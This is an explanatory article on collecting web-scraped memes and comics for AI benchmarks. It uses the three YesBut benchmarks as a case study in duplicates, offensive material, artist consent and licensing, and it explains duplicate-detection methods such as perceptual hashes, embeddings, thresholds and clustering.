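# Collecting web-scraped creative images for AI benchmarks: duplicates, offensive material and copyright

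## What are benchmarks built from social-media images, and who is affected by them?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Some benchmarks consist of pictures that people made to amuse or provoke each other: comic strips, satirical cartoons, and memes, which are pictures that internet users recaption and pass on. Researchers collect these pictures from social media and artists' websites, often by scraping, which means copying content from websites in bulk, usually with a program. People then add descriptions, labels and reference answers, called annotations, sometimes with a model's help. Researchers use the pictures to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer questions in text.

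A test set and a training set can contain the same kinds of files, but developers use them differently. They adjust a model until it fits the training set. They use the test set only to check the finished model, by counting how many of its answers match the references. This count is a poor measure of the model's ability if the model was trained on the same pictures, a problem researchers call contamination. Pictures from popular websites carry this risk because developers also take training data from the open web. Test sets are also much smaller. A thousand images can make a usable benchmark, so a team can look at every one, which is impossible with a training collection of billions.

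### Why memes and comics

Jokes test whether a model understands more than what is visible. In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a meme in which an ancient Chinese official holds an Oscar statuette. A model described the picture correctly but misread it as a comment on political scheming. The official is Zhuge Liang, a strategist of the Three Kingdoms period, mourning Zhou Yu, and the joke is that his grief is a performance.

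Wang and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,253 Chinese and English memes. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave complete explanations for 60.3% of the memes. Its explanations covered the visible content for 92.3% of them but the necessary background knowledge for only 69.7%. It also did much better on the English memes, explaining 76.7% of them completely, compared with 49.9% of the Chinese ones. The two groups came from different websites and cover different topics, so language alone may not explain the difference.

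Many teams have had the same idea. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, survey the field and list at least 46 distinct datasets, from 300 items to 3.8 million. Just over half contain memes. The rest hold cartoons, comic strips, sarcastic posts and the like, including three sets under the name YesBut. Not all are pure benchmarks, since some also serve for training. The survey sorts the tasks into three levels:

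- recognition, where a model says whether an image is humorous or sarcastic, or picks out who the target is;
- interpretation, where it explains the joke or chooses the right explanation;
- generation, where it writes a caption or punchline of its own.

Liang and colleagues call recognition datasets the most abundant, although their inventory lists 19 of them and 29 for the other two levels combined (two datasets appear in both lists). They also tested a range of models on seven of the benchmarks. On MemeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about memes, the best model scored 60.4% and people scored 81.9%. The gap was narrower for choosing the moral of a two-panel comic, where the best model scored 84.7% and people scored 91.3%. Nearly all the models had downloadable weights, and the only commercial one was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the gap may well be smaller for the best current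 systems.

Benchmarks built from comics can also test whether a model can put panels in order. *Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PixelHumor, a benchmark of 2,800 multi-panel comics. The best models tested, which dated from 2024, ordered the panels correctly 61% of the time.

The qualities that make these images good tests also make them awkward to collect. A researcher who cannot use someone else's photograph of a street can take another, but cannot recreate a particular cartoonist's joke. A meme may also have several authors. In MemeBench, 27.6% of the memes refer to at least two source works, and yet another person may have written the caption. People repost images after cropping them, recompressing them or adding a watermark, and the artist's signature is often lost. Some of the humour is meant to offend, so a researcher who removes everything offensive ends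 up with a different, milder test.

### From source to release

A team chooses its sources, downloads candidate images, removes duplicates, filters out unwanted images, annotates the rest, releases the dataset and then has to maintain it. In practice, these steps overlap.

Ryan and colleagues took the comics in PixelHumor from seven series, including *Garfield*, *XKCD* and *Cyanide and Happiness*, chosen to cover different styles of humour. As a result, most of the dark humour comes from *Cyanide and Happiness*, and a model's score on that style largely reflects how it handles one publisher's jokes. It is unclear how common each style is, because parts of the paper's breakdown still carry the drafting note "assumed proportions; adjust with data". Each comic's author, post address and date are best saved at download, because they are hard to recover later.

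The team next removes duplicates, including near-duplicates, which differ from another image only by resizing, cropping, a watermark or a similar small edit. A team that skips this step pays its annotators to explain the same joke twice, and the joke counts twice in every model's score. The team then filters the remaining images using rules, software or visual inspection.

Annotation takes the most labour. For MemeBench, Wang and colleagues screened images by hand for cultural content, a clear meaning and adequate quality, and kept 1,500 candidates. One bilingual annotator wrote an explanation of each. Gemini-3.1-Pro then turned each explanation into a checklist of about 12 yes-or-no items. A further review for safety, ambiguity and image quality removed 247 memes, leaving 1,253.

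Relying on one person's reading of 1,500 jokes is an obvious weakness. To check it, the team had two other people explain 150 of the memes without seeing the reference explanations, and 98% of the references were fully or partly compatible with what they wrote. A second concern is that Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the checklists, served as one of two judges and came first in the ranking. The other judge, GPT-5.1, ranked the 26 models almost identically, which is reassuring about the judging, but both judges used the same checklists, so their agreement doesn't rule out bias in the checklists themselves.

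A team releasing a benchmark can publish the image files or only their web addresses. Ryan and colleagues chose to publish only the addresses, so that the comics stay on their creators' sites, and promised to delete their own copies after the study. After release, a benchmark needs maintenance when links stop working, an artist asks for removal, or someone finds a wrong answer.

### Four ways of getting the images

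The simplest way to collect images is for a person to browse and save them by hand. This is slow, and the selection reflects that person's taste, but the person sees every image and can note whose it is.

Scraping is faster and needs no cooperation from the website, and many researchers turned to it because platforms restricted official access. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how most social media companies gave researchers wide access in the mid-2010s through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs request data directly, and then cut it back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Scrapers now face technical barriers and contract terms. X's terms of May 2026, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* (2026), forbid scraping without the company's written permission. An earlier revision set damages of $15,000 for anyone who breaks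 the terms to view more than a million posts in 24 hours, as the Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech centre at Columbia University, reported. A benchmark of a few thousand memes falls far below that threshold, but the ban applies to scraping of any size. Many scrapers also consult robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs may visit, as Ryan and colleagues did for PixelHumor. The file records what the site's operator allows, but on a social network the operator is seldom the artist, and the file does not settle whether copyright law permits the copying.

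Official APIs permit collection for a fee and under certain conditions. X used to charge a flat $200 or $5,000 but now bills by use, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). X's *How billing works* confirms that there is no monthly minimum, so a small collection may have become cheaper.

Reddit's conditions are harder to reconcile with a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset that other people can obtain. Under Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, researchers need approval before any access, may keep copies only as long as the immediate project strictly requires, and must rerun their queries so that their findings reflect deletions. They also need written approval to share the data. Reddit has a programme for academics as well, and OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes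 its privacy-preserving tools for non-commercial analysis. These tools are better suited to studying communities than to publishing images.

An API may also return a skewed sample. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran two artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok, recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, and looked for them through the companies' research APIs. Up to about half of the posts and up to about 83% of the accompanying data were missing, and some limits amounted to roughly 1,000 requests a week. Meta's research library replaces the original post identifiers, so a researcher cannot look up a known comic by its address, and its API works only inside a closed computing environment.

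The accounts followed election content, and both companies have since changed their rules, so the percentages do not apply to memes. The closed environment matters more for a benchmark, because researchers have to take the images out of it. European law requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to public data, and the European Commission has fined X €120 million for failing to do enough. But the law grants this access for studying risks to society, and a humour test would probably not qualify.

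The remaining route is to use an archive that someone else has made. *Arctic Shift* (Heitmann) offers Reddit data as large downloadable files, through an API and through a web search, and has a form for removal requests. An archive saves researchers months of collecting and lets different teams start from the same file. It also puts a third party between researchers and the platform's rules. If a user deletes a post from Reddit, copies downloaded earlier will still contain it.

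### S-HArM, a collection from an archive

Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, used Arctic Shift to build S-HArM, a dataset for classifying whether someone posted an AI-generated image as humour, art or misinformation. The team took posts from Reddit forums (subreddits) devoted to AI-generated pictures and relied mostly on the communities to sort them. They kept posts in English that had an image, a title of at least four words and an upvote ratio (the share of votes in a post's favour) above 0.9. Where a forum used "flairs" (topic labels that users or moderators attach to posts), the team used those too. Then they read 20 random posts from each forum and dropped the forums with frequent off-topic or poor material.

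This takes little effort, but checking 20 posts from each of the five subreddits covers only about 100 of roughly 34,000. If one in ten posts in a forum were off-topic, a random sample of 20 would still contain no off-topic posts about 12% of the time. The vote threshold also selects pictures the forum already likes, which probably have the most copies elsewhere.

No suitable forum existed for misinformation, so the misinformation images came from X, where volunteers attach Community Notes to misleading posts. The balanced evaluation set held 9,576 image-text pairs, 3,192 per class. A program that detects AI-generated images flagged 82% of them. The other 18% may come from generators that the program misses, or may be real photographs included by mistake.

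Skoularikis and colleagues used this set only for testing. For training, they gathered other posts with real pictures and had an image generator remake the pictures, which produced 87,522 examples in each of three versions. Models trained on these reached at most 71.6% on the evaluation set. The best method got 13.6% of the humour from X right, against 69.6% of the humour from Reddit. The team attributes this to the small number of humorous X posts in the data. Or the model may have partly learned to recognise the platform, because every training example of misinformation came from X and most of the humour came from Reddit. But all the art in training also came from Reddit, and the model still got 72.7% of the art from X right, which counts against this explanation.

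### Who stands to lose what

Artists usually have the least say in how their work is used, even though they have the most at stake. Liang and colleagues observe that researchers frequently scrape creative work without the creator's consent. A copy in a dataset brings no visitors to the artist's site and may not include the artist's name. If the copy is also used as training data, it may help a model imitate the artist's style.

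The person who reposts an image is often not its creator but someone who added a caption or just passed it on. They may later delete the post and assume it is gone. Only people who know the archive exists can use Heitmann's removal form. People whose faces appear in memes are in an even worse position, since many never posted anything. A benchmark can pair their picture with a written explanation of why it is funny.

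Platforms stand to lose revenue from data they could sell, as well as control over who studies them. That control affects research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* warns that scientists who depend on a platform's API may hesitate to publish work based on scraped data for fear of losing access.

Annotators have to look at all the collected images, including those the filter is meant to remove. Ryan and colleagues employed eight undergraduates, warned them about sensitive content such as dark humour, and let them withdraw if it made them uncomfortable.

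Finally, benchmarks affect the people who rely on the scores, such as developers comparing models or researchers repeating a result. Wrong labels and hidden duplicates mislead them. Deleted images do too, because removing an image to protect a reposter also changes the test for everyone who runs it afterwards. Often they cannot get the images. Liang and colleagues give no public link for 13 of the 46 datasets in their inventory.

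## How did one cartoonist's work end up in three benchmarks?

Anton Gudim draws "Yes, But", a series of two-panel comics. In one, a driver stops to let some ducks cross the road and then walks into a Peking duck restaurant. Neither panel is funny alone. Between May 2024 and March 2025, two research teams built three benchmarks wholly or partly from the series and named all three YesBut.

### Three collections in ten months

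Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024) built the first of the three benchmarks for *Cracking the Code of Juxtaposition*. According to an early version of the paper, apparently from May 2024, they scraped the comics from X and Instagram, removed identical images and comics with more than two panels, and cropped out the words "yes" and "but". This left 369 comics, of which 348 passed quality checks.

The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, lists Pinterest instead of Instagram as the second source, and its description of the image collection omits the cropping and the figure of 369. The team may have used all three sites or corrected a mistake. The difference matters because many artists post their own work on Instagram, while people mostly use Pinterest to save pictures they found elsewhere, so a comic from Pinterest is more likely to be a copy posted by someone else. Hu and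 colleagues also write that the comics come "primarily" from Gudim's series, but they don't give the number by other artists.

Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues released their benchmark, *YesBut*, in September 2024. They downloaded images by hand from the series' account on X and kept 283 that they judged satirical. Five annotators described each panel and explained the joke. To enlarge the set, the team used DALL-E 3, an image generator, to redraw each panel from its description, once as a flat stick figure and once as a 3D silhouette. With three versions of each panel, every original image has nine possible left-right pairings, which brings the total to 2,547.

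A graduate student judged which of the new pairings were still satirical. In total, 1,084 images are satirical and 1,463 are not. The satirical group includes all 283 originals, so every non-satirical image is at least partly generated. The same arithmetic gives 1,132 images that contain nothing Gudim drew, although all of them are based on his ideas.

Liang, Hu and colleagues expanded the first benchmark to 1,262 comics from X and Pinterest in *When ‘Yes’ Meets ‘But’* (March 2025). The new set is more varied, with 257 comics containing Chinese text by the team's count.

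The reported counts differ slightly. Liang and colleagues put the first set at 349 comics, one more than the original paper, and their own at 1,264 in some places and 1,262 in others. The lower figures match the number of answer options. Every comic has four candidate titles, and the two papers report 1,392 and 5,048 titles, which makes 348 and 1,262 comics. The team gives the figure of 1,264 when describing its downloads, so it may have dropped two comics later. A difference of one or two will hardly change a score, but it makes it harder for anyone who downloads the set to tell whether it is complete.

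### Duplicates and offensive comics

The teams disclosed different things about how they collected and released the comics:

| | Hu and colleagues | Nandy and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | X and Instagram in the early text, X and Pinterest in the published one | One X account | X and Pinterest |
| Comics kept | 369, then 348 | 283, plus 2,264 generated variants | 1,264 or 1,262 |
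| Duplicates | Removal of identical images; no method or number | No step described | Removal of identical and near-duplicate images; no method, threshold or number |
| Offensive material | Exclusion of offensive, hateful or sexual comics; no definitions | No step described | "Content moderation"; no definitions |
| Permission | From artists, "e.g." Gudim and Liz Climo; no mention in the early text | "With proper consent" | Same statement as in the first benchmark |
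| Release | Annotations and links promised | Image files | Annotations and links promised |
| Licence | None on the project page | Apache 2.0 | None on the project page |

The missing information about duplicates may hardly matter for Nandy and colleagues, who picked comics by hand from a single account, but Hu and colleagues had to merge comics from at least two sites. Social networks recompress uploads, so the same comic downloaded from two sites usually arrives as two different files, and a program that removes only identical files would keep both. A person looking through 348 comics would probably notice a repeat, though, and one author reviewed every item. Liang and colleagues improved on this by also removing near-duplicates, but they gave no method or threshold, so another team can't apply the same rule.

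The criteria for offensive material are just as vague. Hu and colleagues removed inappropriate comics during preprocessing, told their annotators to exclude anything offensive, hateful or sexual, and also dropped comics with ambiguous or controversial narratives. Some of the 21 comics removed as the set shrank from 369 to 348 presumably went for these reasons, but the team gives no breakdown. The expanded set shrank only from 1,264 to 1,262 after the initial filtering, so nearly all the filtering must have happened earlier, and the team gives no figures for it.

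Nandy and colleagues don't describe such a filter, which might have caught some of the images they released. One comic in the preview on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, shows a man who protests against abortion and then leaves his partner alone with their baby. Another shows a traffic light that looks phallic from a distance. The first benchmark's annotators may have excluded these comics as controversial or sexual, or may have seen nothing wrong with them.

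Nandy and colleagues worked on the same series within months of Liang and colleagues, so comparing the two teams' sets could show what a filter removes from one artist's work. Neither team reports such a comparison or cites the other's benchmark.

The preview also contains some weak reference answers. One explanation breaks off after "The image is ironic, because". In another comic, two people happily pet a cat until they read that it is a Russian Blue, and then one of them throws it away. The annotator called the image confusing and could not say why the word "Russian" upset the two people. Satirical variants reuse the original's description, so an error like this can recur in up to eight more images.

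### What the artists agreed to

The early version of the first paper has a copyright statement but doesn't mention permission. In the published version, Hu and colleagues add that they had permission from artists, "e.g." Gudim and Climo, to use the publicly posted comics for the benchmark. They may have got permission between the two versions, or already had it and not mentioned it. The "e.g." makes the statement hard to check, because Gudim and Climo may be the only artists who agreed or two of many, and the set may also include comics by people the team never reached.

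Liang and colleagues repeat this statement word for word in an appendix, although their set is more than three times as large. Gudim and Climo are still the only artists named. The team would probably have updated the statement if it had obtained permission for hundreds of new comics, so the wording is poor evidence that it asked the artists who drew them. The project pages for *Cracking the Code of Juxtaposition* and *When ‘YES’ Meets ‘BUT’* carry the same text.

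Nandy and colleagues write that they downloaded the comics "with proper consent", but don't specify who gave it or what it covered. They identify the source by its X handle without naming Gudim. They also released 119 satirical photographs that various users had posted on Instagram, and mention no consent for those.

### Links or files

The first team promised to publish its annotations for both versions of its benchmark with a link to each comic, much as the PixelHumor team did. Neither project page states a licence, so other researchers are left unsure what they may do even with the annotations, which the team wrote itself.

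Nandy and colleagues distribute the images through Hugging Face, where the *YesBut Dataset* page offers all 1,084 satirical images for download, including the 283 originals, and links to Google Drive folders that hold the non-satirical ones. This makes the test much easier to repeat. The stated licence is Apache 2.0, a software licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute the material, even commercially, if they keep the required notices. But people can only license rights they hold. The page repeats the phrase "with proper consent", which doesn't show whether Gudim agreed to let other people sell his comics.

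The site also stores the 1,084 images under the label "train", although the page describes the dataset as a benchmark. This label is a common default for datasets that nobody has divided into parts. Someone assembling training data could easily take it literally and train a model on comics that probably also appear in the other two benchmarks.

### How the collection affects the scores

Several models were tested on both the original and the expanded version of the first team's test, and some of their scores changed a lot. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model with downloadable weights, chose the right title for 48.8% of the comics in Hu and colleagues' 2024 results, and a model of the same name did so for 68.3% in Liang and colleagues' results. On the other multiple-choice task, picking the comic's underlying message, the score hardly changed, from 69.7% to 71.6%.

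If the model was the same, something about the title task must have become easier. Text in the added comics may be one reason. GPT-4o matched 88.7% of titles for comics with easily translated text and 77.4% for comics with no text. Different prompts or less tempting wrong answers could also have raised the scores. A separate result for the original 348 comics would help distinguish these explanations. Without one, a developer who compares a new model's score on the expanded set with an old score on the original set may credit the model with an improvement that came from an easier test.

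One task in the benchmark by Nandy and colleagues is to decide whether an image is satirical. The best accuracy in 2024 was 57.0%, which the team takes as a sign that there is much room for improvement. A program that always answered "not satirical" would have done slightly better, at 57.4%, because 1,463 of the 2,547 images are not satirical. All 1,463 are generated images, so the same program would score zero on Gudim's originals.

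Even cropping the labels "yes" and "but" affects the test. Hu and colleagues presumably removed them so that a model would have to find the contrast itself. But Liang and colleagues told the model in one of their prompts that the comic shows the same situation from two opposite sides, which reveals about as much as the labels did. Nandy and colleagues left the labels in. These words are also the series' title, so cropping them may have legal consequences.

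### Questions the case raises

It is unclear how many comics the benchmarks share. To count them, someone would have to match a comic that has its labels in one set with a smaller, cropped copy in another, and show that the method doesn't confuse different comics in the same style. They would also have to decide whether a stick-figure version of a joke counts as a new test item or a duplicate. It is also unclear whether two teams given the same definition of "offensive" would filter out the same comics.

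The teams worked at universities in Hong Kong, the United States and India, where the law may have required different permissions to use the comics. Where they needed permission, it is unclear whether an artist's agreement to a benchmark also covers redrawn versions and copies under an open licence. If Gudim deleted a comic from social media, a benchmark that relies on links to his posts could lose it, but the copy on Hugging Face would still be available to download. The other artists in the 1,262 comics would have to find out that their work is there before they could do anything about it.

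## How are copies and near-copies of an image found?

Counting the comics that the three YesBut benchmarks share would require a tool for finding copies, and such tools differ in how large a change they tolerate. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) grades pairs of images by how similar they are. The closest pairs are identical bit for bit. The next closest are copies that differ only in compression or size, followed by copies that someone has cropped, recoloured or pasted into another picture. More distant pairs aren't copies but show the same object, such as two photographs of one statue. A tool that tolerates larger changes finds more copies, but it also matches more pictures that merely look alike.

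### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string. Identical files always get the same string, so a program can find duplicates by computing one string per file and looking for repeats. This is fast, needs no threshold and produces practically no false matches, because different files almost never get the same string.

Changing a single bit of a file changes its cryptographic hash, so comparing these hashes misses recompressed copies. It mostly finds files that a team downloaded twice, for example because one comic turned up under two search terms. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, used SHA-256 hashes to remove exact duplicates from a collection of a million Flickr photographs before testing methods on it that are more tolerant of changes to a file.

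### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is also a short string of bits, but it depends on how the picture looks, so similar-looking pictures get similar strings. One of the simplest is the difference hash, or dHash, which Neal Krawetz developed in his work on photo forensics, according to *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python*. The software library DataEval computes a 64-bit version. The procedure is short:

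1. Convert the image to grey and shrink it to 9 pixels wide and 8 pixels high.
2. In each row, compare every pixel with its right-hand neighbour. Write 1 if the neighbour is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Nine pixels allow eight comparisons, so the eight rows give 64 bits.
3. Do the same for a second image and count the positions at which the two strings differ. This count is called the Hamming distance.

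A row that starts with brightness values of 200, 180, 190 and 90 therefore starts with the bits 0, 1, 0. Brightening the whole picture usually leaves the bits unchanged, because each bit depends only on which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter. Resizing also has little effect, because every picture is scaled to 9 by 8 pixels. The example code in RubyDoc.info's *Dhash* treats two images as very similar if fewer than 10 bits differ.

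Another common method, pHash, compares broad patterns of light and dark instead of neighbouring pixels. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) used it to clean a collection of images for training image generators. The program shrinks each image to 32 by 32 grey pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps only the 64 coarsest patterns, discarding the fine detail that compression damages most. It then writes 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and 0 for the others.

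PDQ, which Facebook developed, uses the same idea but records more detail. A version on pkg.go.dev smooths the image down to 64 by 64 pixels, keeps 256 patterns instead of 64, and by default counts two images as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 of 256 bits. It also computes a quality score from the image's contrast, and a low score can indicate that the image is too plain to hash reliably.

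### How often unrelated images match

Suppose that for two unrelated images each of the 64 bits agrees or differs like an independent coin toss. The chance that at most 10 bits differ is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{64}{k}\Big/\,2^{64}\approx 1.0\times10^{-8},$$

or about 1 in 100 million. A collection of 5,000 images contains 12.5 million pairs, so a team should expect about 0.1 false matches. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so a million images would produce about 5,000 false matches at the same cut-off.

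Photographs come close to this ideal for some hashes. McKeown and Buchanan compared each of their million photographs with 50 others chosen at random. On average, 49% of the 64 pHash bits differed, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for 64 coin tosses. PDQ came just as close to its own ideal. Other hashes did much worse. The results for Blockhash, a 256-bit hash that records the average brightness of blocks of the image, varied as much as those of about 40 coin tosses. Wavehash, which has 64 bits like pHash, gave 5,527 photographs the same hash.

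The hash bits of comics behave much less like coin tosses. Where the background is blank, both neighbouring pixels are white and dHash gives the same bit in every comic. Suppose half of the 64 comparisons fall on white paper and the other 32 behave like coin tosses. The chance that two unrelated comics differ in at most 10 bits is then 2.5%, and 5,000 comics produce about 310,000 false matches, compared with 0.1 if all 64 bits behaved like coin tosses. Real comics will differ somewhat from this calculation, because compression leaves faint noise in white areas that can flip some bits, while a series that always puts its panel borders in the same place makes more bits agree.

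McKeown and Buchanan measured a milder version of this effect by adding the same black border to 250,000 photographs. The average share of differing pHash bits between unrelated pictures fell from 49% to 43%. Even if the bits were still independent, this would raise the chance of a false match at a cut-off of 10 to about 3 in a million, or about 40 false matches when every pair among 5,000 images is compared.

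pHash produced false matches in Aubin and colleagues' collection. It gave a pill icon, a shoe and a memory card hashes that differed by at most one bit, because each image showed a small object in the middle of a white background. A stricter cut-off would hardly help with such pictures. Trimming white margins before hashing, or hashing each panel separately, should help more, but a match between two sparse drawings still needs a second check.

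### Edits that hashes miss

McKeown and Buchanan also edited 250,000 of the photographs and compared each one with its original. They included NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple built with a neural network. The average shares of differing bits were:

| Change to the photograph | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Enlargement to 150% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |
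| Watermark in a corner | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Crop of 5% from every side | 17% | 33% | 6% |
| Black border | 27% | 39% | 8% |
| Mirroring | 49% | 50% | 28% |
| None (two unrelated photographs) | 49% | 50% | 50% |

The cut-off for a match is 10 differing bits out of 64 (16%) for pHash and 31 out of 256 (12%) for PDQ. Both methods therefore easily match compressed or resized copies and usually match watermarked ones. Cropping 5% from each side pushes the average pHash just past its cut-off and the average PDQ hash far past its own. The longer PDQ hash makes chance matches much rarer but also makes PDQ more sensitive to cropping.

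This matters for reposted comics, and the cropped labels in the first YesBut benchmark could hide a match in the same way. Mirroring is easier to handle because a program can also hash a mirrored copy of every picture.

### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network assigns to an image so that similar images get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists in one of two ways. Cosine similarity measures whether they point in the same direction, and reaches 1 if they do. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, and is 0 for identical lists. If every list is first scaled to length 1, then

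$$\text{distance}^2 = 2 - 2\times\text{cosine similarity},$$

so both measures rank the pairs in the same order. A cosine similarity of 0.75, for example, corresponds to a distance of about 0.71.

The choice of network matters more than the choice of measure. A general-purpose network such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, may place two different drawings of a duck close together because both show a duck. Copy detection needs a network that places such drawings far apart. Developers train one on several altered versions of each image, made for instance by cropping, changing colours or adding text. They adjust the network until it places versions of the same image close together and different images far apart.

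Aubin and colleagues used a network of this kind, SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), to look for copies that pHash had missed. It found crops, flipped images, colour changes and added watermarks, but its scores are largely unaffected by the wording of text in a picture. Two bar charts with the same design and entirely different data had a similarity of 0.92, and two pictures with the same portrait and different quotations had a similarity of 0.91. Both pairs were above the team's cut-off of 0.75, so they were counted as duplicates. The pHash values of the charts differed by 20 bits, which was enough to tell them apart, but those of the quotation pictures differed by only 4, which was not.

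Memes can cause the same error, because a network trained to treat added text as a minor edit will tend to match two memes that have the same picture but different jokes. Whether to remove one of them is a separate decision, and a team can't rely on SSCD or pHash to make it.

Some methods combine hashing and embeddings. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a hash computed from the embeddings of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Its calculation of false matches assumes that the bits of the hash are independent, so the result may not hold for comics that share a layout.

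### Controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers make the copies themselves, so they know which pairs a method should find. The largest test is DISC21, which Douze and colleagues built for a competition. It has a million reference images and two sets of 50,000 edited query images. In each set, 10,000 queries are altered copies of a reference image and the other 40,000 match none, because most images a real system checks have no copy in its database.

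Douze and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 100 with a measure that combines precision (the share of reported matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that the method finds) over all thresholds. GIST, a simple method that summarises the directions of edges, scored about 15. Two methods based on neural networks scored 16 and 17, then 36 and 37 after the team adjusted each similarity score for how closely the query resembled known non-copies. This adjustment probably helps more than usual with pictures that resemble many others, such as sparse drawings on white paper.

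*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that severe crops and images pasted onto an unrelated picture were the hardest to match to their originals. But one leading entry still found the original about half the time when only 6–12% of its area was left. The false matches often showed the same face or object from a slightly different angle. A comic strip that repeatedly shows the same character on the same sofa might cause the same mistake.

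DISC21 is a limited guide to memes because it contains fewer text-only pictures than social media does and counts a picture with new text on top as a copy. A method can therefore do well on it by ignoring the caption. A later test set, NDEC, is a harder test of telling look-alikes from copies. According to *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024), 24,252 of NDEC's 49,252 queries resemble a reference image without being copies of it.

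In *Dataset and Case Studies for Visual Near-Duplicates Detection*, Matatov, Naaman and Amir (2022) used images from 4chan and Reddit, which are closer to what a meme benchmark contains. They made 22 altered versions of each of ten images and used them to search for the originals among 64,957 pictures. VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, put the original among the first three results for 92% of the queries. ORB, which matches small distinctive patches instead of the whole picture, did so for 86%, and a network that the team had trained for this task did so for 85%. The test used only ten original images, so these differences may not mean much.

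In a larger test of VGG-16, with 554 originals and 631,018 Reddit images, the share of originals found in the first three results fell to 82%. Heavy noise and large crops were the hardest edits to match. The team did not test pHash as a search method because they considered it poorly suited to extreme edits.

### Choosing a threshold

Every perceptual hash or embedding needs a cut-off, and teams usually choose one by having people label pairs of images as copies or not. A random sample of pairs is nearly useless for this because almost all of them are unrelated. It is better to draw some pairs from each band of similarity scores, as Aubin and colleagues did with bands 0.05 wide. The labels then show which scores separate copies from images that only look alike. To estimate precision for the whole collection, the team has to weight each band's precision by the number of pairs in the band.

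In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wanted to match repeated scans of the same page in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, as well as forms with the same printed template but different entries. They rejected perceptual hashes because scanner noise changes the hashes and filled-in text makes forms with the same template look different.

One study used CLIP embeddings to find the ten most similar training documents for each test document, then checked each pair in two ways. One program counted matching patches in the two images, and another compared the text that software had read from the pages. The researchers labelled 1,528 pairs by hand, set aside 56 unclear ones, and used the other 1,472 to choose the cut-offs. A pair counted as a duplicate if it had at least 100 matching patches and a text similarity of at least 0.2. Every pair that passed was a real match, and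 the method found 82.9% of the 403 real matches.

These figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because they were measured on the same pairs used to choose the cut-offs. The recall also leaves out any duplicate that CLIP didn't rank in the top ten. A team collecting memes could use the same two checks but would have to interpret the text differently, because two memes with matching pictures and different words are probably separate jokes on one template.

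Matatov and colleagues used a simple statistical model to set the boundary between matches and non-matches. They labelled 240 image pairs, fitted the model using each pair's pHash distance and search score, and tested it on 55 further queries. It classified the top search result correctly every time, but only 10 of those results were real matches. For the second, third and fourth results, its accuracy was 93–96%, compared with 86–90% for always answering "not a match".

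Reusing a threshold from another paper is risky because its precision depends on the collection. Douze and colleagues give the example of a method with 80% precision and 60% recall on DISC21, which means 6,000 correct matches and 1,500 false ones. If the reference collection were ten times as large but contained no more real copies, the false matches would rise to 15,000 and precision would fall to about 29%. A benchmark of a few thousand images has far fewer pairs that could match by accident, but a threshold tuned on photographs may still be too loose for line drawings.

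### From pairs to clusters

A matching program returns pairs of images, but a popular meme can have dozens of copies, so the usual next step is to join the pairs into clusters. Each image starts in its own cluster, and whenever two images match, the program merges their clusters. Aubin and colleagues did this with union-find, a standard algorithm.

This method can also group images that don't match each other. With a cut-off of 10 bits, if images A and B differ in 8 bits and B and C in 9, all three end up in one cluster, even though A and C can differ in as many as 17. A collage can cause a bigger error, because a picture that contains two comics side by side may match both and put all their copies in one cluster. If the team then keeps one image per cluster, it loses at least one comic entirely.

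The definition of a copy affects whether matches can safely be chained into clusters. A collection of near-duplicates from MIRFLICKR, a set of Flickr photographs, separates two kinds in its data files, which the University of St Andrews hosts. Images of the stricter kind appear to be edited versions of one original. If A and B share an original, and so do B and C, then A and C must share it too, so chaining is safe as long as each match is correct. This kind forms 1,958 clusters containing 4,071 images, and the largest cluster has 14. With the looser kind, A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. The researchers clustered these images anyway and write that this "seems to work". The largest of these clusters has 59 images.

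A team can limit chaining by requiring every image in a cluster to match the one the team plans to keep, or by looking at all the large clusters. Neither takes long in a benchmark of a few thousand images, where most clusters are likely to be pairs.

The team then has to decide which copy to keep. Choosing the one with the highest resolution is common and easy to automate. Aubin and colleagues combined resolution with a score for visual appeal. For comics, though, the largest file isn't always the best, since anyone can enlarge a poor copy or post a big screenshot of it. A copy from the artist's own account, with the signature and all the panels, is usually better even if it is smaller. The addresses of the discarded copies are also worth saving so that others can check the decision.

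### Searching a large collection

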